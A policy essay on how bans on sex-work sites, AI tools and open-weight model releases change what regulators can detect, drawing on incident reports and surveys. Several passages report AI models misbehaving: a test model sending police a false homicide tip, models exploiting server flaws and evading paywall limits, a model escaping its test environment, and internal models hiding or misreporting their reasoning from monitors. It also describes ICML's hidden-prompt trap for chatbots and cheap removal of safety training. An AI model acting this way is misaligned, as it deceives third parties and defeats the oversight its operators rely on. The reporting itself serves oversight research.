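A regulator usually learns about a harm from a complaint or from records that someone kept and handed over. A ban can cut off both sources. People who have broken the ban may keep quiet, and the services they move to may keep no logs or ignore requests for them. Those designing a ban can encourage witnesses to talk by promising immunity, but this won't recover logs that were never kept.

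### What the FBI lost with Backpage

GAO cites a 2019 document in which the FBI judged that its ability to identify and find sex-trafficking victims and perpetrators had fallen significantly since the authorities seized Backpage in April 2018. FBI officials attributed this largely to the loss of a site that investigators knew well and that generally answered legal requests for information. Investigators knew less about the foreign sites that Backpage's users moved to, and the people who run those sites may not answer American requests voluntarily. If they don't, investigators have to ask a foreign government for help, which can take months or even years.

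Justice Department officials told GAO that an ad alone rarely, if ever, shows that someone is being trafficked. To find that out, a detective needs information from the site's own files, such as who placed the ad and who paid for it.

The public could see more than before in one respect, because many buyers moved to "hobby boards", where clients review the people they have paid, often listing prices, contact details and services. But the head of childsafe.ai, a company that monitors the trade, told GAO that the new advertising sites may not be able to attract or afford staff who can screen ads as Backpage did, and spam and scams had increased.

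The FBI's judgement deserves weight because the bureau had no obvious reason to belittle a seizure by its own government. But GAO gives no figure for the loss, and the document dates from about a year after the seizure, so investigators may have learned to use the new sites since then. GAO also could not separate the seizure's effect from that of FOSTA, which became law five days later. Backpage was also not a public service. Prosecutors charged the people who controlled it, and the indictment discusses the work of its ad moderators at length.

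The FBI's account also makes it less reassuring that Zeng and colleagues found no detectable change in reported trafficking cases after the closures. If trafficking had risen by 25% while the share of cases that authorities detected fell by 20% (both figures are invented), the number of reported cases would have stayed the same.

### Friendlier police in Vancouver

In 2013, police in Vancouver, Canada, issued a guideline that put sex workers' safety first, while officers kept arresting clients. During the guideline's first 11 months, Krüsi, Pacey and colleagues interviewed 31 women who sold sex on the city's streets (*Criminalisation of clients*, 2014).

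Most of the women said their dealings with the police had improved. One said officers stopped her only to ask how she was and whether she wanted to report any violent clients. But most still had reservations about reporting violence, theft or harassment. Many doubted that the police would take them seriously. They had reason to, because the police had badly mishandled the investigation of a serial killer who preyed on women in the city. The women also worried that anything they revealed about where they worked would help officers catch their clients.

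If clients saw a woman having even a friendly chat with an officer, they might drive on or suspect that she was an undercover officer herself. Other people on the street might take her for an informer, which could put her in serious danger.

In Vancouver, a seller who no longer faced arrest could still lose income by giving evidence. This contradicts the assumption, common among supporters of purchase bans, that a seller who has committed no crime has nothing to lose by talking.

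The study can't show whether reporting went up or down, because the researchers did no comparable interviews before the guideline. Reporting may have improved from an even lower level. The research team, which included members of a legal charity and a sex workers' group, favours full decriminalisation.

### Ireland's promise and New Zealand's record

Before the Republic of Ireland banned buying sex in 2017, supporters predicted that more sex workers would go to the police. A manager in the national health service told parliament that the law would encourage them to report violence, robbery and rape, because they would no longer fear incriminating themselves.

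Berry and Frazer (2021), in *How Sex Workers Understand Their Experiences of Working*, interviewed six people who had sold sex in Ireland since the ban. All six were reluctant to call the police in an emergency. One had been raped by a client while working alone, and was angry about having had to work alone and being unable to go to the police afterwards. A migrant feared that officers would blame her instead of her attacker. Another had felt three years earlier that the police were on her side, but no longer did.

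Six volunteers can't show how common these feelings are. Ireland is also an imperfect test of the promise, because the same law doubled the prison sentences for brothel-keeping, an offence that can cover two sex workers who share a flat. In 2019 a court jailed two young Romanian women, one of them pregnant, for nine months. A sex worker in Ireland who calls the police may therefore still be admitting to a crime.

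UglyMugs.ie, an app on which sex workers record bad experiences with clients, provides some broader evidence. Berry and Frazer cite an analysis of its data from 2015 to 2019, which found more violence after the ban while reporting to the police stayed low. The increase may only reflect more people using the app. But the app also records attacks that aren't reported to the police, so its data can show a low reporting rate that police figures alone can't.

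New Zealand went further when it decriminalised sex work in 2003. Krüsi and colleagues point to significant evidence that sex workers there have become more able to report violence. The official committee that reviewed the law in 2008 was a little more cautious, and it relied on impressions rather than a measured reporting rate. Most of those who felt able to comment thought sex workers had become more likely to report violence to the police, but the committee found less willingness to take a case through court.

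In 2014, after the change, a tribunal awarded a New Zealand sex worker NZ$25,000 because a brothel operator had sexually harassed her. She could hardly have brought that claim if the brothel and her work in it had been illegal.

The evidence from the three countries is limited but consistent. It suggests that people report more when reporting doesn't threaten their freedom, home or income. Sparing them from prosecution removes only the threat to their freedom.

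### Spies who wrote to their bosses on ChatGPT

A company that hosts an AI model is in much the same position as Backpage, but its records are far more detailed. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign whose operators had used ChatGPT. The Russian group had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre's local staff apparently did honest research without knowing who they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

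Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the Russian operators used ChatGPT chiefly to write reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make the propaganda itself. The reports described the propaganda, and they were mostly what gave the operators away. From them, OpenAI could learn about work the operators had done elsewhere, including campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia, as Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

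These people were already breaking a rule, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. They used VPNs to get around it instead of going elsewhere, so the company could still read what they wrote. If they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, OpenAI would have had nothing to find.

OpenAI passed information to the authorities and closed the accounts. Closing them was reasonable, but it meant OpenAI could no longer observe the group, which may now use a service with less monitoring. A company in this position has to weigh the harm it can stop today against what it would learn by waiting.

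Even before that, its view was partial. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warned that such groups may use several AI models at different stages of their work, so each provider sees only part of it. The published cases are also OpenAI's own account of its logs, and they cover only the groups it caught.

### A false tip that nobody noticed

Good records are of little use until someone reads them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page contained no description.

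Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September and published an account 11 days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". For 72 days, nearly all of that delay, the log existed but no one at the company had noticed the problem.

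Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, including models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and models that got around a restriction to reach paywalled data. The company judged the cases to have had minimal real-world impact. It notified the government agencies involved and has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is sure its monitoring works.

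This case involved no ban. The testing was lawful, the company had complete records, and no witness feared arrest. The case should trouble people who argue that permitted uses are visible, as well as those who blame OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where the company allegedly spotted the danger and told nobody outside.

Suppose a hosted service logs every conversation, its staff and software examine a fifth of the harmful ones, and the company tells the authorities about half of what it finds. The authorities then learn of about 10% of the harmful conversations (0.2 × 0.5). If a ban pushes all of this use onto private computers, they lose only that 10%, because they never learned of the rest.

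The numbers are invented, but the reasoning can support either side. Overseers lose very little information from a ban on a service that nobody monitors. But if the same company examined 80% of the harmful conversations and passed on everything it found, overseers could lose eight times as much from a ban.

### Who has to report an AI incident

Several laws now require reports of serious AI incidents. They differ in who must report and how quickly.

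| Rule | Who has to report | Deadline | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for a death or the most widespread harms | Fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Fines |
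| New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) | Large developers of the most powerful models | 72 hours | Fines |
| India's 2026 rules for online intermediaries | Online platforms | None | Loss of legal protection for users' content |
| South Korea's guidelines for finance | Financial companies | Immediately | None |

The 2026 law that banned nudification tools also changed where some AI providers in the EU send their reports. Schwab and colleagues note that a defined class of providers now reports directly to the EU's AI Office instead of to national authorities, with the same deadlines. But Article 73 may not produce many reports for a while, because it concerns high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the main duties for those.

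These duties mostly apply to systems that companies may lawfully sell. They can cover a forbidden use of a permitted model, since the provider may have to report what happened if a criminal uses the model to cause serious harm. But legislators can't sensibly rely on them to uncover a forbidden tool, such as a nudification site, because the owner would have to report his own offence.

The Indian rules come closest to an exception. They require a platform to report material to the authorities if it involves an offence that another law already makes reportable. American law similarly requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house. Both put the duty on a company that comes across someone else's crime and has no reason to hide it. A law banning an AI tool could place the same kind of duty on web hosts, payment companies and app stores.

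Outside the EU, reporting requirements are mostly missing or weak. The survey by Schwab and colleagues covers 20 jurisdictions but not the United States or China. Ten of the 20 had no duty of their own to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI. Of the 27 reporting provisions, including voluntary ones, 19 set no consequence for not reporting. None of the 20 jurisdictions had a binding duty to report near misses.

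It is harder to say what these laws have revealed so far. Schwab and colleagues warn against reading the number of reports as the number of incidents, because so many of the rules are vague about what must be reported or by when. They cite the AI Incident Database, a public collection that recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more people paying attention.

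Some of the most informative disclosures have been voluntary. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each described AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. The public knows about Philadelphia's false tip because Anthropic chose to publish it. The tip injured nobody, so the mandatory schemes would almost certainly not cover it either.

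### Bans with nobody assigned to notice

A ban needs some way to detect breaches, and legislators often don't provide one. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions on AI uses, capabilities or outcomes in the 20 jurisdictions. Of these, 56% do not specify who would notice a breach. Most of the rest either leave the regulated company to monitor itself or do not make clear who should monitor it. Only about eight of the 127 identify an independent monitor, such as a certification body or the police.

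Absolute bans are the least likely to name a means of detection, with 27 of 39 naming none. Conditional bans do better because they usually belong to a system of regulation that already has inspectors and paperwork. Someone who has to prove that she meets the conditions creates records in doing so. Under an absolute ban, a company that complies has nothing to record, and a company that breaks the ban has a reason to avoid keeping records.

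This doesn't prove that nobody enforces the absolute bans, because the survey covers only what is written in the rules. Some of the bans are in voluntary guidelines, which no one would expect the police to enforce. Laws against murder don't name a means of detection either, and the police still investigate murders. But a murder leaves a body or a missing person whose relatives ask questions, whereas people don't know when an AI system secretly infers their political opinions. The lack of a monitor is therefore a serious gap in a ban on such systems.

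Nudification lies somewhere between the two, because some victims find out. Police figures alone will be a poor guide to whether bans lead more victims to come forward. In England and Wales, creating a fake became a crime only in February 2026, so recorded offences start from zero and can only rise. Sharing one was already illegal, so reports of sharing are the fairer comparison. If those reports jumped after February 2026, the new law or its publicity may have encouraged victims to speak, but sharing itself may also have increased.

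Helpline calls could help tell these explanations apart, because helplines take calls whether or not the law has changed. If helpline calls stayed level while reports to the police doubled, victims had probably become more willing to go to the police. If both doubled, abuse had probably increased.

### Shadow AI in water and power companies

People most often claim that bans hide AI use when they are discussing workplaces. Much of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell, such as Microsoft, which surveyed UK employees. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) comes from researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, who have less of a commercial interest. They interviewed 32 managers at 27 communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026.

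Managers at 26 of the 27 described shadow AI as common, and one guessed that 80 or 90% of people used it. Staff mainly wanted help with drafting, summarising and looking things up. The managers had found no sign of anyone secretly running AI agents that act on their own. Even administrators with special access to computer systems used unapproved tools, and one manager admitted preparing a technical report with one.

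The only organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early in ChatGPT's rise. The block may have worked, but the manager who reported this could speak only about use that the organisation had observed. A company that blocks chatbots on its network will see none there, even if staff still use them on their phones.

One manager elsewhere warned that a ban could move use to personal devices, where "we can't see it at all". Several managers preferred to monitor use and then talk to the people involved. One organisation's software, which looks for sensitive data leaving the network, raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Another organisation saw large numbers of documents going into ChatGPT. At a third, staff had uploaded code containing personal information, which was a privacy breach.

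Those examples show what an employer would lose if AI use moved entirely to private phones. They also show that an employer can see a problem without fixing it. Several managers played down the incidents because no customer data had leaked or nothing terrible had followed. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues worry that repeated small breaches come to seem normal, so that an organisation stops reacting to the warnings it receives.

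Many organisations supplied an approved tool, most often Microsoft's Copilot, and a few blocked the public chatbots only after doing so. The managers thought approved tools reduced shadow AI but didn't end it, since staff went elsewhere when the approved tool lacked something they needed. All 27 organisations blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek after the government advised against it. Banning a single product gives people much less reason to hide their use of it, because they can do the same work with another.

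The interviews are still weak evidence about bans themselves. Managers know only what their software detects and what people tell them, and they guess at the rest. Neither this study nor Microsoft's survey compares similar workplaces with and without a ban. Network logs would be a poor measure for that comparison, because a ban changes what they can detect.

### Reviewers and authors who kept quiet

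Academic publishing offers a way to check what people do without asking them. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, had some reviewers agree not to use AI at all and allowed others to use it in limited ways. The organisers then added invisible text to the papers' PDF files telling any chatbot to put certain phrases in its review.

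They caught about 500 reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to, in roughly 800 reviews (around 1% of the total), and rejected nearly 500 papers linked to those reviewers. The trap worked only on people who gave a chatbot the whole file and kept the planted phrases in the answer, so more careful rule-breakers will have escaped. Still, it shows that overseers can sometimes find hidden use without a confession or a log. The trap will work less well next time, now that reviewers know to look for it.

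Authors rarely disclose their use of AI, even to journals that allow it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing*, examined more than 5,000 journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI, usually one that permits it if authors disclose it. They also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about one in a thousand, disclosed any use of AI. Yet signs of AI writing had risen steeply across the journals, and at least as fast at those with a policy.

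Some authors who didn't disclose their AI use may have thought that correcting their grammar didn't count. Others probably feared that an editor would think less of the paper. Neither group stayed silent because of a ban. If critics of bans expect people to disclose their AI use as soon as it is allowed, these figures are evidence against that. A complete ban at those journals would have deprived editors of at most 76 honest disclosures.

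Where people hardly ever disclose their AI use even when it is permitted, as with AI-assisted writing, a ban reduces what overseers learn mainly if it also removes their other ways of detecting that use. Editors can examine the text of a paper whether or not AI is banned, but an employer whose ban pushes staff from a monitored network to their own phones can no longer see what they do with AI.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

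In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what air traffic control's clearance allowed them to do. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made much the same mistake there and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at other airlines.

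In 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration started a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details. A pilot who files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. The scheme has since collected more than two million reports.

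AI has nothing on that scale, but India is moving in this direction. Indian government guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents with no threat of a penalty for reporting, and a committee on AI in finance has recommended a tolerant approach to companies that report in good faith. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions and found that only India had left out penalties on purpose.

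The aviation scheme would suit an employee who pastes a client's file into a chatbot by accident. It fits less well if her employer has banned the chatbot, because then she used it deliberately and only the leak was a mistake. An employer's promise not to sack staff who report leaks would cover that case.

The employer would also have to limit what it does with the information. The women in Vancouver stayed silent even though the police had largely stopped arresting them, because a report could still drive off their clients. Staff will learn to keep quiet too if every report of a mistake leads the employer to block another useful tool. Blocking the tool will sometimes be right, but an employer who wants to keep hearing about problems could first try to fix the reported fault and tell staff what it did.

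A voluntary reporting scheme can't measure how much harm there is, since nobody knows what share of pilots or employees come forward. It would also draw few reports from people who mean harm. A man who makes fake nudes of his colleagues will not report himself in exchange for leniency, because he needs leniency only if someone catches him.

Outsiders may have to look for harms like that, and they need protection too. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies' terms of use can forbid the tests that independent safety researchers want to run, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing her account or being sued. They proposed that companies promise not to punish research done in good faith and disclosed responsibly. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

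However, only the law, not a company's promise, can protect someone who tests an illegal tool. Mantzarlis's proposal to let regulators test nudification sites with donated photographs would extend the same idea to a banned product. An inspector could then discover that a site ignores its own consent checkbox before any woman finds a picture of herself and reports it.

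## Bans on releasing models

A ban on releasing an open-weight model can push people towards hosted models. This may let overseers see more of how people use AI, because developers can't monitor or recall downloaded copies. A ban on using a hosted chatbot can have the opposite effect, by pushing people towards private models that nobody monitors.

"Release" can mean publishing a model's weights or letting customers use the model on the company's computers. If a government forbids only publishing the weights, the company can still offer the model to customers on its computers. Even if the government forbids both, the company's staff can still use the model.

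### Where the use goes

Some people who can't download a new model will use a hosted one instead. Others will download an open-weight model from another country, or a leaked copy of the banned one. If the developer doesn't offer a hosted version either, the model stays in use only inside the company. Outsiders can learn different things about the model and its use in each case.

| Route | Who can examine the model | Who can see how people use it | Who can withdraw it |
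|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The company; customers can only test its answers | The company and anyone it tells | The company |
| Foreign or leaked weights | Anyone with the skill and the computers | Usually only the user | Nobody |
| Internal use only | The company and any inspectors it has to admit | The company and any inspectors it has to admit | The company |

As an invented example, suppose that without a ban on publishing a new open-weight model, people would make 1,000 harmful requests to private copies of it, and nobody would notice any of them. With the ban, people make 300 of those requests to a hosted service and 500 to a foreign open-weight model, and never make the other 200. If the hosted service detects a fifth of the harmful requests it receives, it detects 60, up from zero.

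The gain may be smaller in practice, because people planning crimes have the most reason to avoid a service that keeps records. The 300 requests would then come mostly from careless or impulsive people, though a hosted service can still refuse those requests.

Governments can also cut off access to hosted models, sometimes without intending to. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Some probably moved to another company's hosted service, but if anyone switched to a downloaded model, no provider could see how they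 used it.

### Open-weight models from China

As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American or European ban on publishing weights would leave them online. They are still some months behind the leading hosted models, but *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was among the models quickly closing the gap. By October people could download the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that such models are cheaper than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that customers can adapt them and run them on their own machines.

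Chinese companies have started to limit what they release. MiniMax's new model M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that nobody had publicly broken before, found serious unknown flaws in widely used software, and escaped from its test environment and attacked the company's own systems. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax left some of M4's capabilities out of the public version and will offer them separately to a small number of approved Chinese research institutions. DeepSeek has published stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Ma's article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper that has reason to present Chinese companies as responsible. But a company loses customers when it delays or limits a release, so doing so is better evidence of caution than a promise is.

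The use of larger open-weight models is also easier to observe. M4 has 2.7 trillion parameters. Even if a user compresses each one to half a byte, the model needs about 1.35 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what an ordinary laptop has. Most people who want to run it privately will have to rent computers. The rental company may not see what they ask the model to do, but it knows who is paying and how much computing power they use. There is no such record when someone runs a smaller model on their own laptop.

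Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted a download link on 4chan. A ban on publication might increase the reward for stealing a model, since nobody could download it legally. A government that bans publication would also need to make sure that companies protect their weights.

### Models that never leave the company

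More than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard or even impossible to control in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

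An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Recent events support this. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face. Sources also told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it, so even the company's monitors may miss what a model is doing.

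Restricting a model to internal use reduces some risks. Criminals can't ask it for help unless they work at the company or break in. But outside researchers can't test it either, and customers can't complain about it. The public may learn of a dangerous fault only if an employee talks to a journalist, as happened here, or if the model damages something outside the company.

Keeping models internal could also make open-weight models more attractive. Suppose the best open models are six months behind the best public hosted ones and keep improving at the same pace. If the leading companies stopped releasing stronger models, the open ones would catch up in six months and then pull ahead. Anyone who wanted the most capable model available would then have a reason to leave a monitored service. Mills describes an option that would weaken this effect, in which companies keep their strongest models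 to themselves but let outsiders benefit through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics.

A law that applies only when a company releases a model doesn't cover models used only within the company. Coverage of internal use is a major difference between two bills that American legislators put forward in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Under MONITOR's approval rule, a company worried about failing the review could keep using the model internally.

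Other proposals would let outsiders into the companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that California legislators want independent auditors stationed inside the companies. An auditor's value depends on what information she can see and who receives her findings. If she reports only to the company that pays her, the public learns little more than before.

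### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release believe that technology becomes safer when more people can examine it. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, organised a joint statement in 2023 that made this argument and rejected the idea that only tight private control can protect society. Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* made an earlier version of the argument about software: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

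A researcher who has a model's weights on her own machine can run tests the developer objects to, and the developer can't stop her by closing her account. She can also study the model's internals as well as its answers. But the comparison with ordinary software is imperfect, because a programmer can read a faulty line of code and correct it, while nobody can read a model's billions of weights in the same way. And when a developer does fix a flaw, people who have already downloaded the model can keep using the old version.

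Supporters also don't want a few companies or officials to decide who may use AI. Bolt (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target*, a commentary on the conservative site Townhall, argues that large AI companies are promoting federal regulation that would limit their open-source competitors. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that OpenAI wants mandatory rules based on what a model can do, including independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. OpenAI could benefit from such rules even if they were good, so its motives don't settle whether they are. The June export directive is better evidence for Bolt's worry about gatekeepers. One letter from a government department led to customers worldwide losing a tool, and people with their own copies would not have lost it.

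Opponents of open release mainly object that it is irreversible. A company that waits can still release the model later, so waiting keeps more options open when nobody yet knows how dangerous the model is.

They also object that users can remove a published model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. The developer's safety tests are therefore weak evidence of what a published model will do for someone who wants to misuse it. Leaving a dangerous ability out of the model, as MiniMax says it has partly done with M4, should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, though a determined user might train the ability back in.

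Outside researchers could get much of the benefit of openness without a public release if companies let them study the weights on company computers. That would be safer than sending them copies, as Meta did with LLaMA. But someone would have to choose the researchers, so this arrangement would not satisfy people who object to gatekeepers.

### From monitoring to permission in the United States

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models instead of restricting them. It thought the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions then, but it did not rule out later ones. That was reasonable given the models of 2024, none of which could do what MiniMax says M4 can do.

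American policy has since moved towards controlling releases. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Together, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described an earlier Senate draft in September. That draft combined a similar power with a duty of care for AI companies, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. The three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

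Congress has passed none of them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If open-weight models remain less than 18 months behind the leading models, people could download models as capable as today's best before the main rules began.

A House bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The company could shut down a model it hosts, but not other people's copies of an open-weight model.

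Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports. The bill makes some sense if people will download a model anyway, because American officials can question an American developer.

State laws are less restrictive. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws can give regulators more information about a developer without stopping a model's release.

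### Conditions in Europe and registration in China

The EU has no general ban on open-weight models. As adopted in 2024, its AI Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties unless their model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", in which case they have the same duties as other developers, including reporting serious incidents. But a developer that can't see how people use its model can report only what others tell it, so the same duty produces less information about an open model than about a hosted one.

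China proposed new export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, prohibiting 14 and restricting 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The draft would bar companies from exporting large models trained on the most sensitive national data, or AI agents built for defence. It would also prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports.

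Open-source models get much easier treatment. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. According to that account, open-source technology would receive a licence automatically, and developers could export it as soon as they reported it. The rules would not cover anything already public, so they could not be used to recall GLM-5.3. Giving foreign customers access to a hosted model would not count as exporting technology, which is almost the reverse of the American directive in June.

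The Chinese draft therefore works mainly as a register for open models. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some exporters have had to register in advance since the day the draft appeared. Chinese officials will know which companies are releasing which models, but no one will learn how people abroad use them. China could still tighten the rules. Webster notes that in a July speech Xi Jinping called both for open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable.

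### Models just below the line

Most of these laws have to define which models are powerful enough to regulate, and several do so by the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The EU's 2024 law presumed systemic risk above 10^25, a tenth as much. China's draft also uses 10^26, but would cover a model below that threshold if it had more than 2 trillion parameters or if its capabilities were among the ten best in the world.

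A developer whose model took 9.9 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties under SB 53's rules for frontier models, even though the model is probably about as capable as one just over the threshold. The developer may have stopped there on purpose. Schwab and colleagues note that, by outside estimates, neither Mistral AI of France nor Cohere of Canada has trained a model that reaches the threshold.

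A fixed computation threshold also covers fewer models of a given capability over time, because developers learn to do more with the same computation. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every 8.4 months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with a tenth of the computation in about 28 months, though the plausible range is about 18 to 43 months. Even at the slow end, developers could match a model that has to be reported today while staying below the threshold in under four years.

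Cheaper hardware makes the problem worse. Kembery also cites a Washington think tank's forecast that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years. A model that cost $100 million to train would then cost $100,000, which many criminal groups could afford. Kembery, writing in 2024, warned that progress might slow. But if the forecast is roughly right, a ban on releasing models with a particular level of capability will eventually have to cover far more developers than any regulator could watch.

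China's top-ten test avoids part of this problem because the threshold rises as models improve. But once ten better models exist, an older model drops out of the top ten without becoming any less dangerous.

Rules based on capability, which OpenAI prefers, are better in principle, since what a model can do matters more than how much computation it took. But somebody has to test the model first, and a regulator can't test a model it doesn't know about. It would make sense to combine capability tests with a computation threshold. Developers would notify the regulator of any model above a low threshold, and would take on the expensive duties only if the model failed a test for dangerous abilities. A small developer would then have a short form to fill in, and the regulator would know that the model existed.

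Incident reporting rules have thresholds too. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act, which found that neither law has a way to combine related incidents that are too small to report individually. Suppose a rule requires a report when an incident causes $1 million of damage (an invented figure), and the same fault costs 30 companies $100,000 each. Nobody has to report it, even though the damage totals $3 million. The comparison also found that neither law has a way to bring a case to the authorities early on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. This omission is serious for open-weight models, because the time to act on an irreversible danger is before the model is published.

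### What a few months are worth

A ban on publishing an American model can do a lot of good even if Chinese developers will publish an equally capable one six months later, provided people use the six months to prepare. Eventually everyone who wants the capability will have it, so in the long run *s*, the share of uses the ban stops, is zero.

In an example with invented numbers, a new model could make two harms easier. One is a disaster that would cost £10 trillion, counting deaths as well as damage, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each month that the capability is freely available. The other is a type of fraud that costs 1,000 victims a month £2,000 each. Defences that end both problems will be ready in two years. People are exposed for 24 months without a ban and 18 months with one. The ban also costs £50 million a month in useful work that people would have done with the model.

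| | Rare disaster | Common fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm per month of exposure | £1 billion | £2 million |
| Harm avoided by a six-month delay | £6 billion | £12 million |
| Useful work lost | £300 million | £300 million |
| Net effect of the ban | £5.7 billion gained | £288 million lost |

The ban shortens the exposure by a quarter in both cases, but only the disaster is harmful enough to justify it. Fraud victims can also get compensation, and banks improve their checks by studying real cases, so delaying the fraud would delay some of that learning. The harm from an engineered pandemic would outweigh anything learned from it.

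The result depends heavily on the assumption that defences will be ready on a fixed date. If defenders start work only when the model becomes public, they will still need two years, and the ban will have delayed the dangerous period by six months without shortening it. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish between weakening attackers and strengthening defenders. A temporary ban weakens attackers only until it ends, so most of its lasting value comes from what defenders do before then.

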